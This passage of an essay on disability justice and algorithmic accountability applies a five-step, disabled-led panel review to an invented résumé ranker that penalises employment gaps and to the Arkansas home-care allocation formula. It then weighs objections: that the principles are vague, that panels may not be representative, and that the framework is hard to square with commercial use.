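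The fifth step has to come before launch, while the organisation wants the panel's agreement and has a reason to offer good terms. Once people have been harmed, it has a reason to deny responsibility, as the Robodebt victims found. The Canadian standard covers much of what the agreement needs, including a timetable for answering complaints, anonymous challenges, a public register of harms, and contracts that the buyer can end if the system gets worse. It requires organisations to explain how people can seek redress but does not specify what anyone would receive, so the agreement should.

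Nobody has to give a panel a veto, but legislators could require public agencies to grant one or make it a condition of public funding, and a trade union could bargain for one. A panel without a veto can still publish its verdict and reasons.

### An invented résumé ranker

Suppose a chain of garden centres tries out a résumé ranker for one spring. These are the invented facts:

- 4,000 people apply for seasonal jobs, and the ranker picks 1,000 of them for interview.
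- The vendor fitted the ranker to the chain's hires over the previous six years. In those years, recruiters usually put aside any application with a gap of more than six months in the work history.
- The personnel director bought it to save the recruiters' time, without consulting disabled people or considering another method.
- In a confidential survey, 400 applicants report a disability. A hundred of them have a gap, mostly because of illness. So do 500 of the other applicants, because of childcare, prison or unemployment.

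| Applicants | Applied | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, with a gap | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Disabled, without a gap | 300 | 84 | 28% |
| Not disabled, with a gap | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Not disabled, without a gap | 3,100 | 892 | 29% |

An auditor finds that the ranker selected 480 of 2,000 women and 520 of 2,000 men, an impact ratio of 0.92. The auditor, who is more careful than most, also checks disability. The ranker selected 88 of 400 disabled applicants (22 per cent) and 912 of 3,600 others (25.3 per cent), a ratio of 0.87. Both ratios are above 0.80, so the ranker passes and the chain keeps it.

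A panel would reach a different verdict. At the first step, former applicants describe how the recruiters treated gaps in their résumés, so the panel knows what to look for. The evaluation continues past the second step, because reading 4,000 applications takes weeks and it is reasonable to want help. But the panel also learns that nobody considered a short form asking applicants which days they can work and what they know about plants. At the third step, a dozen people who have had long illnesses submit their résumés twice, once as they are and once with the gap closed up. Their average rank is about 700th with the gap closed up and about 2,600th with it visible.

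In the fourth step, the panel checks how the recruiters did without the ranker and finds that they interviewed 6 per cent of applicants with employment gaps the previous spring. Refusing the software would return these applicants to recruiters who treated them almost as badly as the ranker did. The panel therefore suspends the ranker until the vendor removes the penalty for gaps, and asks the chain to tell its recruiters not to penalise gaps either. The chain can use the ranker again if a second test shows that gaps no longer affect the rankings. If the vendor refuses to remove the penalty, the chain should not buy the ranker.

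The trial has already harmed applicants, so the chain also owes them repair. If gaps had made no difference, and these applicants were otherwise as well qualified as the rest, about 150 of the 600 would have had interviews, but only 24 did. The chain cannot tell which of the 576 people it turned down would have been the other 126, so it has to write to all of them, explain what happened and consider them first for the next vacancies.

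An auditor who had compared applicants with and without gaps would have found the problem in minutes, but audit rules list sex and race, and none list gaps. A lawyer might also help an applicant who had been ill, since the ADA's screening-out rule may well cover a penalty for medical leave, but only if the applicant found out about the penalty. The panel's advantage is that it asks earlier and asks people who know where to look, not that it has a kind of knowledge auditors and lawyers lack. It also reaches further than disability law, because 480 of the 576 applicants have no disability. Sins Invalid's commitment to organising across movements would give the parents and former prisoners among them the same claim to a second look.

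The verdicts can also differ in the other direction. Suppose a disabled people's organisation persuades the chain to guarantee an interview to any disabled applicant who meets the basic requirements. The chain interviews 240 of the 400 disabled applicants (60%) and 760 of the 3,600 others (21%). The impact ratio for applicants without disabilities is 0.21/0.60, or 0.35, and an auditor who applied the four-fifths threshold to them would report a serious problem. The panel would probably approve of the guarantee, and American disability law allows it.

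### The Arkansas care tool

An audit for disability bias would have made little sense in Arkansas, because everyone whose hours the formula set was elderly or disabled, so there was no comparison group. An auditor could have compared men with women, or people with different diagnoses, which might have exposed the missing conditions. But if the formula had halved everyone's hours, it would have passed the audit because every group would have fared alike. Wang and colleagues distinguish critics who measure differences in outcomes from structural critics, who examine the power a system gives an institution over people. Only the structural critics would have objected to halving everyone's care.

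If a panel had examined the tool in 2015, before it cut anyone's hours, the panel would have heard at the first step that people who lose care at home can end up in nursing homes. It might also have heard that some nurses were more generous than others, which was a fair reason to want a common standard.

The process would probably have ended at the second step. The department had not given the public adequate notice. The officials in charge also later testified that they did not understand the algorithm, so they could not have told a panel why it gave one person four hours and another six.

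If the department had found someone to explain the formula, testing it would have been easy. The department already used the same assessment to decide who qualified for care, so it presumably had many people's answers on file. It could have run the formula on those answers to see what share of people would lose hours, which turned out to be 47 per cent. A panel member with cerebral palsy could have asked the department to remove that diagnosis from her record and run the formula again. Her hours would not have changed, which would have led somebody to ask why.

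The panel would then have withheld the formula and kept everyone's hours as they were. Judge Marshall ordered much the same in 2016, but only after people had gone without care. An agreement under the fifth step would have barred any reduction until an appeal was over. It would also have had to provide compensation for injuries such as bedsores, because restoring the hours would not undo them.

Stopping a system is easy once its faults are known, so a fairer test of the procedure is whether the evidence it requires existed in 2015. Most of that evidence did exist then.

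Later events in Arkansas are a harder case for the procedure. Participants as well as lawyers got the formula withdrawn. Kevin De Liban told van Toorn that people on the programme went to public and legislative hearings until the legislature told the department to find another system. Under the replacement, 30 per cent of participants were judged ineligible. A withdrawal agreement therefore has to say what will happen to people's care afterwards, and any replacement has to go through all five steps. Even so, no panel could have enlarged the state's budget or overruled the federal official who ruled out going back to nurses' discretion. If legislators wanted to spend less on home care, the procedure would have made them do it openly, but people would still have lost hours.

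### Are the principles too general to decide a case?

Two panels could both follow the ten principles and still disagree about the garden centres' ranker. One might accept it once the gap penalty was removed, while the other might reject any ranking of people by their expected usefulness to an employer. Tang and colleagues likewise offer their own framework as "generative" rather than as a prescriptive method.

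Defenders of the principles can fairly reply that legal standards also start out vague. "Reasonable" accommodation meant little until agencies and courts had applied it to thousands of people. Precision also has drawbacks. The committee behind the Canadian standard deliberately chose broad requirements because disabled people's needs vary so much and AI changes so fast. But courts publish their reasons and follow earlier rulings, and disability justice has no such body of decisions. Panels could start one by publishing their reasons and the limits they set. Until then, the principles are more useful for choosing an evaluation's questions than for answering them.

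The principles can also conflict, because what gives one person access may create a barrier for another. Tang and colleagues give the example of a video meeting in which blind members may care most about visual privacy while deaf members want to see visual cues. Cross-disability solidarity obliges each group to care about the other's needs, but it does not settle whose needs take priority. Often both can be met, as when a blind member leaves her camera off while the interpreter and the people speaking keep theirs on. Berne wrote in the 2015 draft that a group can meet some access needs collectively and others privately.

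Conflicts over money are worse, because in a fixed care budget an extra hour for one person is an hour less for someone else. A panel could reasonably give priority to the people a lost hour would hurt most, such as those who cannot turn over in bed. The principle of leadership by those most impacted gives some support to this choice, but it is about who leads and includes no rule for dividing a budget.

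### Who can speak for disabled people?

A panel may not resemble the people it represents, and an employer may not know whom to ask. The Mozilla Foundation's essay cites a Harvard Business Review report in which 76 per cent of employees with disabilities had not disclosed their disability at work. Swenor's point about surveys applies to panels too, since an agency that recruits from its own records will miss anyone who isn't in them. The organisations that could choose members are also short of money. Rick Burgess of the Greater Manchester coalition said that after fifteen years of austerity the few groups left were "running kind of on fumes". If every employer needed a panel, the same few people would have to sit on all of them.

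Fifty employers that buy the same ranker could cut costs by sharing one panel and one set of tests. Panel members could rotate and publish their disagreements. A dozen people still cannot represent everyone, so the panel's powers should be limited, and its approval should not take away anyone's right to opt out, appeal or sue.

The panel's veto should also be limited to systems that an organisation imposes on people, and exclude tools they choose for themselves. Otherwise the panel could forbid a blind man to use software that reads his post to him, overriding the person it claims to speak for.

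### Can an employer use an anti-capitalist framework?

Sins Invalid rejects valuing people by what they produce, but a garden centre hires people to produce something. In a draft, Berne compares the present order to a machine in which no one can stop any single gear, and concludes that "we must dismantle this machine". On a literal reading, no company could use the framework honestly, and every evaluation of a hiring tool would end at the second step.

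Some people in the movement work with systems they object to. Stimpunks, for example, describes its approach to AI tools as harm reduction, which means limiting the damage from a practice that one cannot end for now. Someone whom the ranker rejected because of a year spent in chemotherapy benefits from the panel's work this spring, even if capitalism remains in place. The drawback is that the panel's approval makes the chain look good. Panel members could reduce this effect by publishing their remaining objections when they approve a system. Disabled people's organisations and unions can also carry out much of the procedure without the company's consent, if the law gives them access to the documents.

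An employer that rejects the politics of disability justice can still learn from the tests. The gap penalty was a bad rule even by the chain's own standards, because it made the chain turn away people who could have sold plants well. The disagreement returns when a tool predicts output accurately and the people it ranks last are disabled. The chain will want to use the ranking, but using it would violate the principle, and the procedure can only record this disagreement, not resolve it.

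### Adding the word "justice"

Berne complained in 2015 that people were adding the word "justice" to existing work "while doing nothing to shift either process or end goal".

The garden centre chain could easily do the same by paying a dozen testers, holding three meetings, buying the ranker it had already chosen, and publishing the result as a disability justice assessment. Berne's complaint suggests checking whether the process and the goal have changed. The process has changed if somebody outside the company could have stopped the purchase. The goal has changed if the chain started out wanting to save recruiters' time and the second step led it to want something different, such as finding people who could do the work with some adjustments.

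A chain that gave its panel a real veto would pass the check on process. It would probably fail the check on the goal, since it would still be looking for the cheapest way to staff its tills and greenhouses. It should then call this an accessibility review with a disabled-led veto, so that applicants know what protection they have. Outsiders could also count how often a panel stops or substantially changes a system. If it has reviewed twenty systems and never done either, the company may have proposed only good ones, but the panel more likely has no power.
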